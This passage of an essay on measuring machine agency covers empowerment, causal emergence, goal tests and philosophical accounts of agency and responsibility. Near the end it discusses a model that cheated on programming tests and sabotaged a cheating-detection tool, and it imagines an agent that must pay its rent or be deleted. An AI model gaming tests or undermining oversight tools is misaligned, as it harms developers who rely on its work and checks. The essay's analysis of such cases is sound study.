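Empowerment also measures only potential influence. A cart that never leaves its crossroads has the same 2 bits as one that moves often. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings, not of the controller. The cart would have 2 bits whether a trained network or a child with a joystick steered it. The cart doesn't need a goal either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes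 that no goal variable appears in its version of the formula.

An engineer can lower the cart's empowerment by interfering with it. If she stops it at the crossroads on half of its trips, at random, before it can turn, its action makes a difference only half the time, and its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. But a motor that failed equally often would have the same effect. A drop in empowerment can show that a machine has lost influence, but not whether a person caused the loss.

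### When a coarse description has stronger causes

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure whether a system's large-scale states have stronger causal relationships than its small-scale ones. He calls such a case causal emergence, and it would partly answer Kim's argument that a machine's circuits cause everything it does. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes his theory as the first quantitative theory of emergence based on step-by-step dynamics and causal measures that use interventions.

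Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called effective information. To measure it, an experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the chosen states and the states that follow them.

One of Hoel's examples has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. The eighth state never changes. If the experimenter starts the system in each state equally often, then each state is also equally likely to come next, so the entropy of the next state is 3 bits. In seven cases out of eight she has chosen one of the wandering states, and log₂ 7 bits of uncertainty remain. In the other case no uncertainty remains. The effective information is therefore

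3 − (7/8 × log₂ 7) ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we group the seven wandering states into one state, W, and call the eighth F, then W always leads to W and F always leads to F. If the experimenter starts the system in each half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. Leaving out detail has raised it by about 0.46 bits. Hoel compares this to the codes that engineers use on noisy lines, where a sender avoids errors by using only signals that the receiver can tell apart.

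Critics object that the result depends on the chosen interventions. In the detailed experiment, the system starts in the eighth state one time in eight, but in the coarse one it starts there half the time. The definition also gives the scores for the two combinations that Hoel leaves out of the comparison:

| How often the experimenter chooses the eighth state | Score with eight states | Score with two groups |
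|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In each case, she chooses the other seven states equally often. If she uses the same starting frequencies for both descriptions, grouping makes no difference, so the entire gain in this example comes from changing the experiment.

Hoel replied in 2016 that nature may also intervene on systems with statistical regularities, so the coarse pattern of interventions need not be the experimenter's invention. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined over a dozen measures of causation from several fields and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, adds that it would make no sense to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved. This is a good defence of choosing interventions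 separately at each level, but he also accepts that a theory of causal emergence should not rely on this choice.

His revised theory is based on sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows when the cause occurs. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs without it. Any one of the wandering states has a 1/7 chance of leading to a particular next state, while W is certain to lead to W. These probabilities don't depend on how often the experimenter chooses each state, so the revision answers the objection in this example. A sceptic can still say that part of the gain comes from making a less specific prediction, just as it is safer to predict that somebody will win a lottery than that Ann will.

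The new theory also allows several levels of description to contribute at once, whereas the old one picked out a single best level. Hoel acknowledges that the new theory still has practical limits. The investigator has to choose an order in which to merge the states, and the number of possible groupings grows very fast, from 4,140 for eight states to 115,975 for ten.

Deterministic machines can show causal emergence too, if different states lead to the same next state. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits when he groups the gates. But if every state leads to a different next state with certainty, no grouping can raise the effective information.

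This makes causal emergence hard to combine with List's argument that a deterministic machine can have open options. Grouping the even and odd clock counts at the cart's tied junction replaces two certain outcomes with an uncertain one, which weakens the causes. So a defender of machine agency cannot use that description of the junction to show both that the cart has open options and that its higher-level causes are stronger.

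Engineers deliberately build causal emergence into digital chips by designing them to treat a range of low voltages as 0 and a range of high ones as 1, so that small fluctuations do not affect the result. Thompson's evolved circuit, which nobody designed, depended on physical details that engineers normally suppress, so it would probably show less causal emergence than an ordinary chip that does the same task. If so, ranking the two by causal emergence would put the designed chip above the evolved circuit.

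### Testing for goals

The measures so far do not test whether a system is trying to achieve anything. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions in different situations) if their actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

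0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

and if it goes left, 30%. An experimenter who usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, should see it start going left. The same should happen if the ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 75% of the time.

A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if someone widened the pipe. A thermostat also fails this test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. This test seems better than one that ranks a clock above a thermostat, because it depends on how a system would respond to changes and not just on how regularly it behaves.

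Kenton and colleagues then consider the thermostat's designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat *together with* the process that created it is therefore an agent. The same is true of a machine trained by trial and error. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy usually cannot adapt. Kenton and colleagues call it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

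By this test, Thompson's search procedure is a better candidate for agency than the circuit it produced. Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft, might pass even though its language model is fixed, because it revises programs that fail. An experimenter could change what happens when Voyager hits a block and see whether its later programs take account of the change.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that whether the method finds an agent can depend on how an investigator draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues use extra variables, called mechanisms, to represent rules such as the mouse's policy, but they do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. An investigator can describe essentially the same situation with or without these variables, and the method finds an agent in one description and none in the other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* adds that the method is theoretical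 and cannot be applied in practice.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. They say that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices about four things:

- **Boundary:** someone holding a stick might count as an agent with or without the stick.
- **Source of action:** whether an action starts within a system depends on which causal variables an investigator uses.
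- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
- **Adaptation:** a machine that always gives the same answer to the same question looks adaptive if any change in its answers counts, and fixed if only a change in its rule does.

The argument about goals is the strongest. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, so investigators cannot identify a system's goal from its behaviour alone. They also need a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as Dennett's appeal to what is useful for prediction.

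Agency can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both speeds are real. Physicists can convert one speed into the other exactly, but Abel and colleagues describe their case about agency as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Until someone provides a rule for converting between frames, two investigators who disagree about a machine's agency may not be able to tell whether they disagree about the machine or only about the frame.

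Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence in a footnote, because it would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They look inside the system and sort it into one of three classes:

- **Class I** systems react to their input and have no memory. Apart from noise, someone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the output.
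- **Class II** systems have memory, but a fixed rule governs how they transform their input.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs.

They hold that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent. They illustrate Class II with a simulated memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. For Class III, they add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity. When they fed in a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's response settled to a constant strength, while the adaptive one's kept changing.

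They classify thermostats inconsistently, placing the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, though these are two names for the same kind of device. By their own definition, an on/off thermostat should not be in Class I, because knowing that the heating is on does not tell you whether the room is at 12°C or 17°C. The "thermostat" in their simulation switches according to a timer, whatever its input. They also say they do not seek to quantify adaptivity precisely, despite the word "quantifiable" in the title.

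The line between Class II and Class III raises a deeper problem. In a Class III system, a second rule governs how the first one changes, and in the simplest version Kagan and colleagues describe, that second rule is fixed. If an investigator counts the changing rule as part of the system's memory, the system has memory and one fixed rule, which makes it Class II. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks under Class III, although engineers often run a trained network with its weights fixed. Their classification therefore seems to depend on the kind of choice about adaptation that Abel and colleagues describe.

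### A measure that includes the designer

These measures relate a machine to its surroundings, its causes and effects, or its goals. None includes the designer as a variable, so a clock would get the same autonomy score whether an engineer had planned every wheel or its parts had fallen together by accident. Kenton and colleagues come closest to including the designer, but they count the designers as part of the agent, which doesn't help measure the machine's independence from them.

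Any measure of a machine's independence from its designer would have to compare the machine's behaviour with something about her, and each kind of independence needs a different comparison. For unforeseen behaviour, the comparison is with her predictions. If she states probabilities before the machine runs, an outcome to which she gave probability q surprises her by log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose she thinks a cart is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction, but a detail of its program makes it turn left every time. Each turn surprises her by 1 bit, but would not surprise someone who had worked through the program. If a fair coin toss decided each turn instead, she would still be surprised by 1 bit, but nobody else could have predicted the turn better. The useful quantity is her average surprise minus that of the best-informed observer, which is 1 bit for the programmed turns and zero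 for the coin tosses.

This score would depend on the designer as much as on the machine. She could reduce it to zero by running a simulation beforehand, while an identical cart built by a careless colleague would score higher.

The extent to which behaviour is unspecified could be measured by how uncertain someone would still be about it if they knew everything the designers laid down, including the code, the training score and the test conditions. An investigator would then have to work out how much of that uncertainty comes from the machine and how much from its data, users and surroundings. The lamp with the button shows that it may not be possible to separate these sources cleanly.

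Measuring unintended behaviour requires a record of what the designers wanted. Entropy cannot provide this, because two equally probable outcomes contribute equally to it even if one is welcome and the other is disastrous. Researchers would have to ask the designers to rank possible outcomes in advance, including many that the designers had never thought about.

Control is easier to measure, because empowerment already has nearly the right form. An investigator could measure the channel capacity from the designer's commands to the machine's later behaviour. If the designer can only choose between letting a robot run and stopping it, and the robot reliably obeys, the capacity is 1 bit. It falls to zero once the robot is in a sealed pipe with no radio link. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* similarly measures how much a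 person can influence the future while a robot acts alongside them, though that person need not have designed the robot.

The robot in the pipe would score zero for surprise if its designer had predicted every turn, even though she had lost all control over it. To combine these results into a single degree of independence, someone would have to decide how many bits of surprise a given loss of control should count as, because information theory does not specify this.

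## What agency requires besides independence

A robot in a sealed pipe is beyond its designer's control, and a loose wire can make a computer do things that nobody foresaw. Neither kind of independence shows that the machine is trying to achieve anything. Philosophers have proposed further requirements for agency, and they disagree about which machines meet them. Three machines illustrate the differences: an on/off thermostat, the chip that Thompson evolved to tell a low tone from a high one, and Voyager, the Minecraft player that uses a language model to propose tasks and write programs for them.

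### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of agency that would cover machines, animals and organisations without requiring free will or mental states. They proposed three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it.
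- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system meets or fails these criteria only at a chosen level of description, or "level of abstraction". Floridi, in his chapter of the collection edited by Kroes and Verbeek, argues that some levels are still better than others, because people can compare levels by how much they explain.

If an observer records the room's temperature and whether the heating is on, the thermostat is interactive. It is not adaptable, and it is not autonomous because it switches only when the temperature changes. Floridi reaches the same conclusion about an imaginary hospital thermostat that also monitors the patients' well-being, though he would count it as an agent if it could change state by itself and regulate its own criteria for operating.

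Thompson's circuit is also interactive, and it is not adaptable, because its 1,800 bits stayed the same once the search was over. Whether it is autonomous is harder to decide. When Thompson warmed the chip, the output for one tone became slightly unsteady. Someone who recorded only tones and voltages would then see the circuit change state with no change in its input, so the circuit would meet the criterion for autonomy because of a malfunction.

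Anyone who watches Voyager play can see it meet all three criteria. It digs up blocks and reacts to what it finds, it proposes its next task without human input, and the programs it saves change what it does later.

Floridi uses a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 to show how much depends on the level of abstraction. Menace plays noughts and crosses and consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves, and the operator picks a bead at random to choose Menace's next move. After each game, the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made if it lost, adds one if the game was a draw, and adds three if it won. After enough games Menace stops losing.

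A spectator who sees a single game cannot tell that Menace learns. One who follows a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and Floridi says Menace is not adaptable at that level. He says the tournament view is the appropriate one for modern software, since users usually cannot read the code. Oddly, this means a company could decide whether its program is an agent by choosing whether to publish the code.

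Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, object that the designer does not share the user's view. They consider programs controlled by a table and distinguish three cases: the program cannot modify the table, can modify it, or can modify it completely. They conclude that a program that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent. It may look autonomous to its user, but its designer can see that it differs from a human being. They hold that the designer still has a strong moral responsibility even if the program can rewrite the whole table, learn, and have intentions of a sort. The thermostat and the evolved circuit are like programs that cannot modify their tables. Voyager can add to its store of programs but cannot rewrite its language model, so it falls between the first and third cases.

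A user's ignorance cannot turn a program into an agent, but seeing how a machine works should not automatically rule out its being one. A neuroscientist who could see every connection in a child's brain might find that fixed rules govern how the connections change, and the child would still be learning to read. In the same way, the beads explain how Menace improves without showing that the improvement was an illusion.

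The larger problem is that none of the three criteria involves a goal. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point this out and add a fourth condition, normativity, meaning that specific goals guide the behaviour. They find that systems built on large models meet the four conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI. They also accept that users set the goals at the start. By that standard, the thermostat, set to 20°C, also has a goal.

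### Johnson's moral entities

Floridi and Sanders also held that an agent is a *moral* agent if it can do good or evil. A thermostat that learned from its patients would be a moral agent by this definition, though they did not think it would be responsible for anything. In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. On the traditional account she set out, a moral agent has mental states that cause its outward behaviour, and that behaviour affects someone who can be helped or harmed. She thought computers met every condition except the one about mental states. Even if people could describe a computer as having such states, she said, it would have no intentions to act, because intentions arise from an agent's freedom.

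Johnson distinguished computers from stones because designers build certain behaviour into an artifact on purpose, and users rely on it when they act. She concluded that moral evaluation should cover the designer, the artifact and the user together.

In a chapter for Kroes and Verbeek, Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish three things people mean by the agency of artifacts. One is causal efficacy, or making a difference to what happens, which all three machines do. Another is acting for somebody, as an estate agent does. The thermostat acts for a householder and Voyager for its researchers, but it is hard to say whom Thompson's circuit acts for. Johnson and Noorman regard this second sense as a metaphor, useful for explaining what software does but risky if people forget it is a metaphor.

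The remaining sense is autonomy, and Johnson and Noorman warn against confusing two meanings of the word. Engineers call a vehicle autonomous if it operates without immediate human control, while moral philosophers call a person autonomous if she can choose and act for reasons. All three machines are autonomous in the engineer's sense. Johnson and Noorman think that no artifact is autonomous in the philosopher's sense, so it would be a mistake to infer anything about a vehicle's moral standing from the fact that it drives itself.

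They also question whether a machine is a separate thing that could be autonomous. Johnson's refrigerator seems to keep itself cold, but it does so only because she plugs it in and pays her bills, and because the staff of Dominion Virginia Power come to work. People treat the box in her kitchen as separate and overlook everything outside it. This is a useful corrective but a weak objection to agency, since Johnson also depends on the power company, farmers and doctors, and nobody doubts that she acts.

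They distinguish people from artifacts mainly on the grounds that people act for reasons, while an artifact's behaviour results from causes. If List is right that goals can be causes, the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The important question is then what a machine would need to have a goal.

### Having something to lose

One answer is that a goal must matter to the system that has it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde developed this idea in *Defining Agency* (2009) from simple models of the first living cells. They set three conditions, which a bacterium swimming towards sugar illustrates. First, an agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. The bacterium is distinct because it builds and repairs its own membrane. Second, the agent must be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings, which they call interactional asymmetry. The bacterium drives its own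 swimming, whereas a speck of dust drifts. Third, the agent must regulate what it does by certain norms. Swimming towards sugar is better for the bacterium than swimming away, because without food it will fall apart.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an organisation that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and thereby helps to sustain itself. A candle flame sustains itself for a while by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not look for more wax when the candle burns low. They say explicitly that the definition is not restricted to living things.

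None of the three machines satisfies this requirement. If the heating fails and the room drops to 5°C, the householder suffers, but it makes no difference to the thermostat. A wrong voltage likewise made no difference to Thompson's circuit. Voyager comes closest because its Minecraft character loses health without food, so something is at stake inside the game. But the program still exists after the character dies.

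The biologist Johannes Jaeger similarly argues that AI "agents" only imitate agency. Living things manufacture themselves, he says, and can therefore set their own goals, whereas somebody outside an algorithm provides both its goal and the environment it runs in. He adds that engineers isolate software from hardware as far as they can, while a living thing has no such division, and that algorithms deal only with well-defined problems. Thompson's circuit is an exception to the point about hardware, since its behaviour depended on the particular patch of silicon, and in that respect it resembles an organism more than Voyager does. But it did not make or repair any of its parts, so depending on its material did not give it goals.

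In 2024 Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the 2009 conditions to language models. They concluded that a model such as ChatGPT, which they called a "library-that-talks", is not an individual in the required sense, because its own activity did not produce it and does not directly affect it. They also found that it does not generate its own norms and only partly meets the condition of being the source of its interactions. Software that lets a model start tasks by itself, as Voyager's does, helps it meet this last condition but does little to help it meet the others.

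Suppose, though, that a company gave a language-model agent a bank account and left it to earn the rent for its servers. If it ran out of money, it would be deleted. The program would keep itself going by regulating its dealings with customers. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that it still does not build its own parts, though it could pay somebody to replace them. If they accepted it as an agent, the idea of a stake would imply, strangely, that the program had come closer to agency by getting a bank account than it would have by becoming more intelligent.

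*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) connects this view with emergence. It traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy, and says that in such systems actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. A ball settles into equilibrium at the bottom of a bowl, but a bacterium in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, so a living one has to keep working to avoid this. Here the emergent feature that leads to agency is an organisation that maintains itself. Whether a designer foresaw the behaviour is irrelevant, so a chemist who built a self-maintaining cell exactly to plan would still have made an agent.

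### Learning from rewards

The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends a less demanding view. In a 2024 article, he argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. These systems try out actions, receive a numerical reward after each, and adjust themselves to get more reward in future. Some also use a model of their environment to work out where different actions would lead before choosing one. Butlin thinks it is reasonable to say that these model-using systems act for reasons.

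Psychologists test for a similar difference in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters give it the same food followed by an injection that makes it ill. If the rat presses less when it returns to the lever, before the lever has delivered any more food, it must have been pressing *in order to get* that food. If it presses as often as before, the pressing is a habit. A machine that only stores a score for each action behaves like the rat with the habit, changing only after the action has produced the worse result. A machine that predicts the results of its actions can change at once, provided it has registered that the food is now worth less.

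The thermostat does not learn, so it is not a minimal agent of this kind. Thompson's search procedure used a score much as reinforcement learning uses a reward, but the circuit never received the score and could not respond to it. Voyager revises programs that fail and plans its next steps in words, but it does not train its language model on rewards as it plays. It is debatable whether a plan written in words serves the same function as a search through a model of the environment.

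Jaeger could object that a programmer chose the reward, and that nothing bad happens to the machine if it scores zero. That is true, but pursuing an outcome seems different from standing to gain from it. A ninety-year-old woman who plants an oak waters it and protects it from deer because she wants it to grow tall, although she will not live to sit in its shade. People who think agency requires self-maintenance can reply that she could never have had such a goal without a body that had kept itself alive for ninety years. But that is a claim about where goals come from, and it needs a separate argument.

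Leonard Dung, another philosopher, avoids a single dividing line. On his account, which also appeared in 2024, a system has a profile of agency with five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. Here is one rough way to fill in the profile for the three machines:

| Dimension | Thermostat | Evolved circuit | Voyager |
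|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Corrects the temperature in one way | Produces a voltage for each tone | Tries another program when one fails |
| Autonomy | Runs unattended at a setting | Runs unattended near 31°C | Chooses tasks within a brief |
| Direct effect on the world | Heats a house | Changes one voltage | Changes a simulated world |
| Planning | None | None | Several steps |
| Acting for reasons | No | No | Disputed |

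The thermostat scores higher than Voyager for its direct effect on the physical world, so the three do not rank in the same order on every dimension. This is a strength of the account, because it separates questions that the word "agent" conflates. It also means that we cannot tell from the profile whether Voyager is *more of an agent* than the thermostat without deciding how much each dimension counts.

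van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that degrees are not enough. We rely on machines but do not trust them, they say, and calling a system an agent changes what we expect of it, so there must be a difference in kind between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent. Their test is whether things can be "up to" the system. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it is not up to a Mars rover whether to explore. They require the agent's actions and goals to depend on its surroundings, on what it is able to do, and on what it has learned and achieved over time as an individual. They judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that adding memory and tools to such models might produce one.

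Dung's profile is compatible with a dividing line between agents and other things. Height comes in degrees, but a fairground can still set a minimum height for a roller coaster. The fairground sets that minimum for a purpose, and the line for agency would probably also depend on whether people want to predict a system, trust it or blame it.

The condition about individual history separates Voyager from the other two machines. Thermostats from the same factory will still do the same thing in the same room after ten years. Two copies of Thompson's circuit on the same patch of silicon would also behave alike, because they were shaped by the search that produced the circuit and not by anything they did themselves. But two copies of Voyager that start out identical in different Minecraft worlds will later save different programs and attempt different things because of what each has done.

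### Whose goals are they?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within the rigid boundaries of preprogrammed objectives, but they do not rule it out for future systems. Some people hold the stronger view that no designed system could have goals of its own, since whatever it pursues results from how somebody made it.

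List's point that nobody chooses their genes applies here too. Evolution gave us hunger, but a hungry person still wants lunch for her own sake. Defenders of the stronger view can answer that evolution has no intentions, whereas a designer intends a machine to do its job.

Upbringing is a better comparison for that reason. Suppose two parents decide before their daughter's birth that she will be a violinist. They play her recordings in the cradle, give her a small violin at four and praise her whenever she practises. At twenty she loves playing. Most people would say that the ambition is now hers, particularly if she has seriously considered giving it up and decided not to. The goal came from her parents' intention, but she now weighs it against her other goals and acts on it.

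Parents never have complete control, but the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a case in which somebody does. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote in a woman named Mary. She arranges its atoms so that thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain action, and she has planned everything else he does as well. Ernie is not a puppet. As Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, quotes the case, he is mentally healthy, controls himself well, and acts after deciding by rational deliberation that the action is best. Mele's argument runs:

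1. Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way a normal one does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele was writing about people, but Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a similar comparison between designed machines and manipulated humans to argue that such machines cannot be responsible. Premise 2 complicates this use of Ernie. If it is true and our universe is deterministic, then our own actions are no freer than Ernie's, and the case does not show any special defect in machines.

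The argument gives no reason to think that Ernie lacks goals. He deliberates, judges one action to be best and does it for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether he is free, but he is plainly an agent in the sense that he acts to achieve goals. If Ernie is an agent even though his life was planned in every detail, then the fact that a machine has a designer cannot by itself show that it lacks agency, though having a designer may still matter for responsibility.

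Philosophers have attacked both premises. In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) examines four ways of understanding the argument and finds that none threatens the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Schlosser concentrates on premise 2. He points out that a zygote has very few properties compared with those Ernie will acquire and encounter in thirty years, so Diana could not control his life through the zygote alone. She also has to put it where every later circumstance will interact with it as she planned. The zygote and the circumstances must therefore be designed to fit each other, which is not the case for ordinary people, even if determinism is true.

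Schlosser also considers Eduard, who developed normally. Diana arranges a situation in which she knows he will make a promise and break it. This does not seem to excuse him, because the situation only brings out the kind of person he already is. But Schlosser thinks it would clearly make a difference if she had also arranged every circumstance that formed his character.

By this standard, people who build machines resemble Diana to varying degrees. The thermostat's designer planned its response to every temperature. Thompson arranged all the circumstances that formed his circuit, including the tones and the score, but did not plan any of its connections. The people who trained Voyager's language model also controlled the circumstances that formed it, and Voyager's developers gave Voyager a brief, but nobody chose a Minecraft world so that Voyager would build a particular tool on a particular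 day.

The designer's lack of foresight helps the case for a machine's agency. The less its makers planned what it would do, the less it resembles Ernie, and the weaker the objection that it is only carrying out somebody else's plan. But removing this objection doesn't show that the machine is an agent, since a device that tosses coins is even less like Ernie than Voyager is and has no goals.

### Reasons, noise and malfunction

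Opponents of machine agency can accept all of this and still argue that emergent behaviour is evidence *against* it. The philosophical basis of their argument is a distinction between two kinds of explanation. We explain why a roof collapsed by describing what caused it, but we explain why a woman crossed the road by saying what she crossed it for. Brey is among those who want to reserve the word "agent" for beings whose behaviour has the second kind of explanation. According to Johnson and Noorman, he fears that extending it to artifacts would destroy the distinction between actions and mere events. The argument is then:

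1. An action is something that the agent's own reasons explain.
2. When a machine does what its designers wanted, *their* reasons explain its behaviour.
3. When it does something they did not want, only causes explain it, such as noise, a mistake in the program or a broken part.
4. So a machine's own reasons never explain what it does.

If this is right, emergent behaviour makes a machine look less like an agent, because it is the part of the machine's behaviour that nobody's reasons explain. Rehak (2025) takes a similar position in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. He says that AI systems get their intentions from outside and that their answers vary because developers deliberately built in random parameters. He attributes apparently emergent behaviour in digital systems, such as crashes caused by high-frequency trading, to "complex randomness or error".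 He adds that when a system fails to fulfil its purpose, the manufacturer corrects it, as people do with tools.

Johnson and Noorman describe the same practice with clocks. If the hands of a clock run a few milliseconds fast, nobody cares. If they turn backwards, we say that the clock malfunctions, not that it has decided to go the other way.

Rehak is right that trading crashes do not show agency, since the 2010 crash served no goal of the market's. His explanation is less convincing because, according to the official account, the selling program followed its instructions rather than acting randomly. His requirements for agency also include a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. These may be reasonable requirements for moral agents, but they are too strong for agents in general, since a dog chasing a ball may meet neither.

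Premise 2 is also doubtful. When an employee does what her employer wants, the employer's reasons and her own both help explain it. But the argument depends mainly on premise 3, and the example of a trained dog shows the problem with it. Suppose a man gives his dog a biscuit whenever it brings in the newspaper, and the dog begins to bring in the neighbours' newspapers too. He didn't expect this, and it defeats his purpose, but we wouldn't call it noise or a malfunction, because the dog does it for the biscuits. Behaviour can therefore go against a trainer's purpose and still serve the animal's own goal. Premise 3 is true of machines only if nothing in a machine plays the role that wanting biscuits plays in the dog, and an opponent has to show that case by case.

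Someone who claims that an unexpected behaviour served a machine's goal also has to say which goal, and then test whether the behaviour depends on it. William James described one test in 1890, contrasting iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who finds a way round the wall that keeps him from Juliet. An investigator can likewise block the machine's usual route to a result and see whether it reaches the same result another way. She can also change the conditions so that the behaviour no longer produces the result, and see whether the machine stops doing it. A third test is to give the machine false information. A goal-seeking system should then make errors that match the false information, whereas static on a line would be unaffected.

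The thermostat does surprisingly well on some of these. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer to get back to 20°C. If someone holds a lit match under it in a cold room, it switches the heating off, which is the mistake we would expect given its false information. But if the boiler breaks, it can only go on calling for heat, because it has only one means of pursuing its goal, if "goal" is the right word.

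Thompson's circuit did not compensate for overheating, so its wavering output looks like noise. The robot that swings back and forth in a corner fails James's test. Layzell's accidental radios would probably have just lost their signal in a shielded room, because they had no way to look for another source. The model trained on insecure code is harder to test, because an investigator can't try to block the result its hostile answers were meant to bring about until somebody names one.

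The model that learned to cheat on programming tests and then sabotaged a tool for detecting such cheating is a better candidate, because the sabotage could serve an obvious goal. Researchers could ask it to write two equally difficult tools, one that would catch its cheating and one that finds spelling mistakes. They could also tell it falsely that the spelling tool will catch cheating. If the model sabotaged only the tools it had been led to believe would catch cheating, that would be good evidence that it was protecting its cheating. If it sabotaged both tools equally often regardless of what it was told, the sabotage would look more like a general habit of doing bad work.

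## Who is responsible for behaviour nobody designed

If a model sabotages its own developer's software, the developer is the one harmed, whether the model was protecting its cheating or had only picked up a bad habit. Cases where someone else is harmed are harder. The victim wants to know who is responsible, and the makers may truthfully say that nobody told the machine to do it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named this problem after looking at how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manual tells the operator what a device will do, and so passes control of it from the maker to her. (For candles, everybody knows the manual already.) Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement:

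1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives on the basis of them.
2. The maker of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The operator cannot do so either.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does, and nobody else is.

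One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, but not that it will never strand anyone before then. Errors are part of how the system works, because it learns by trial and error while the building is in use.

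Matthias says that such behaviour "must be attributed to the machine itself", which is very close to the third premise of the argument for machine agency, but his argument does not depend on this claim. He leaves open whether machines are really intelligent, because the gap he describes is in human responsibility. If he is right, emergent behaviour could leave nobody responsible even if the machine is not an agent.

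### Answering for the release

Premise 2 is most plausible when it concerns particular events. Matthias imagines a manufacturer who knows that 97% of its lifts work within 1% of their best performance, and says this statistic does not help with responsibility because it doesn't rule out errors. But a firm that sells 10,000 of these lifts can expect about 300 to do worse. It cannot predict which ones, just as a drug company cannot predict which patients will have a bad reaction. People still expect the drug company to test for reactions, print a warning, and withdraw the drug if they are too common.

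Matthias grants part of this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He is right that it is different, but it covers a large share of the cases that worry people. A maker who releases a machine knowing that it will behave unpredictably makes an ordinary, informed choice, even though she does not foresee the particular accident.

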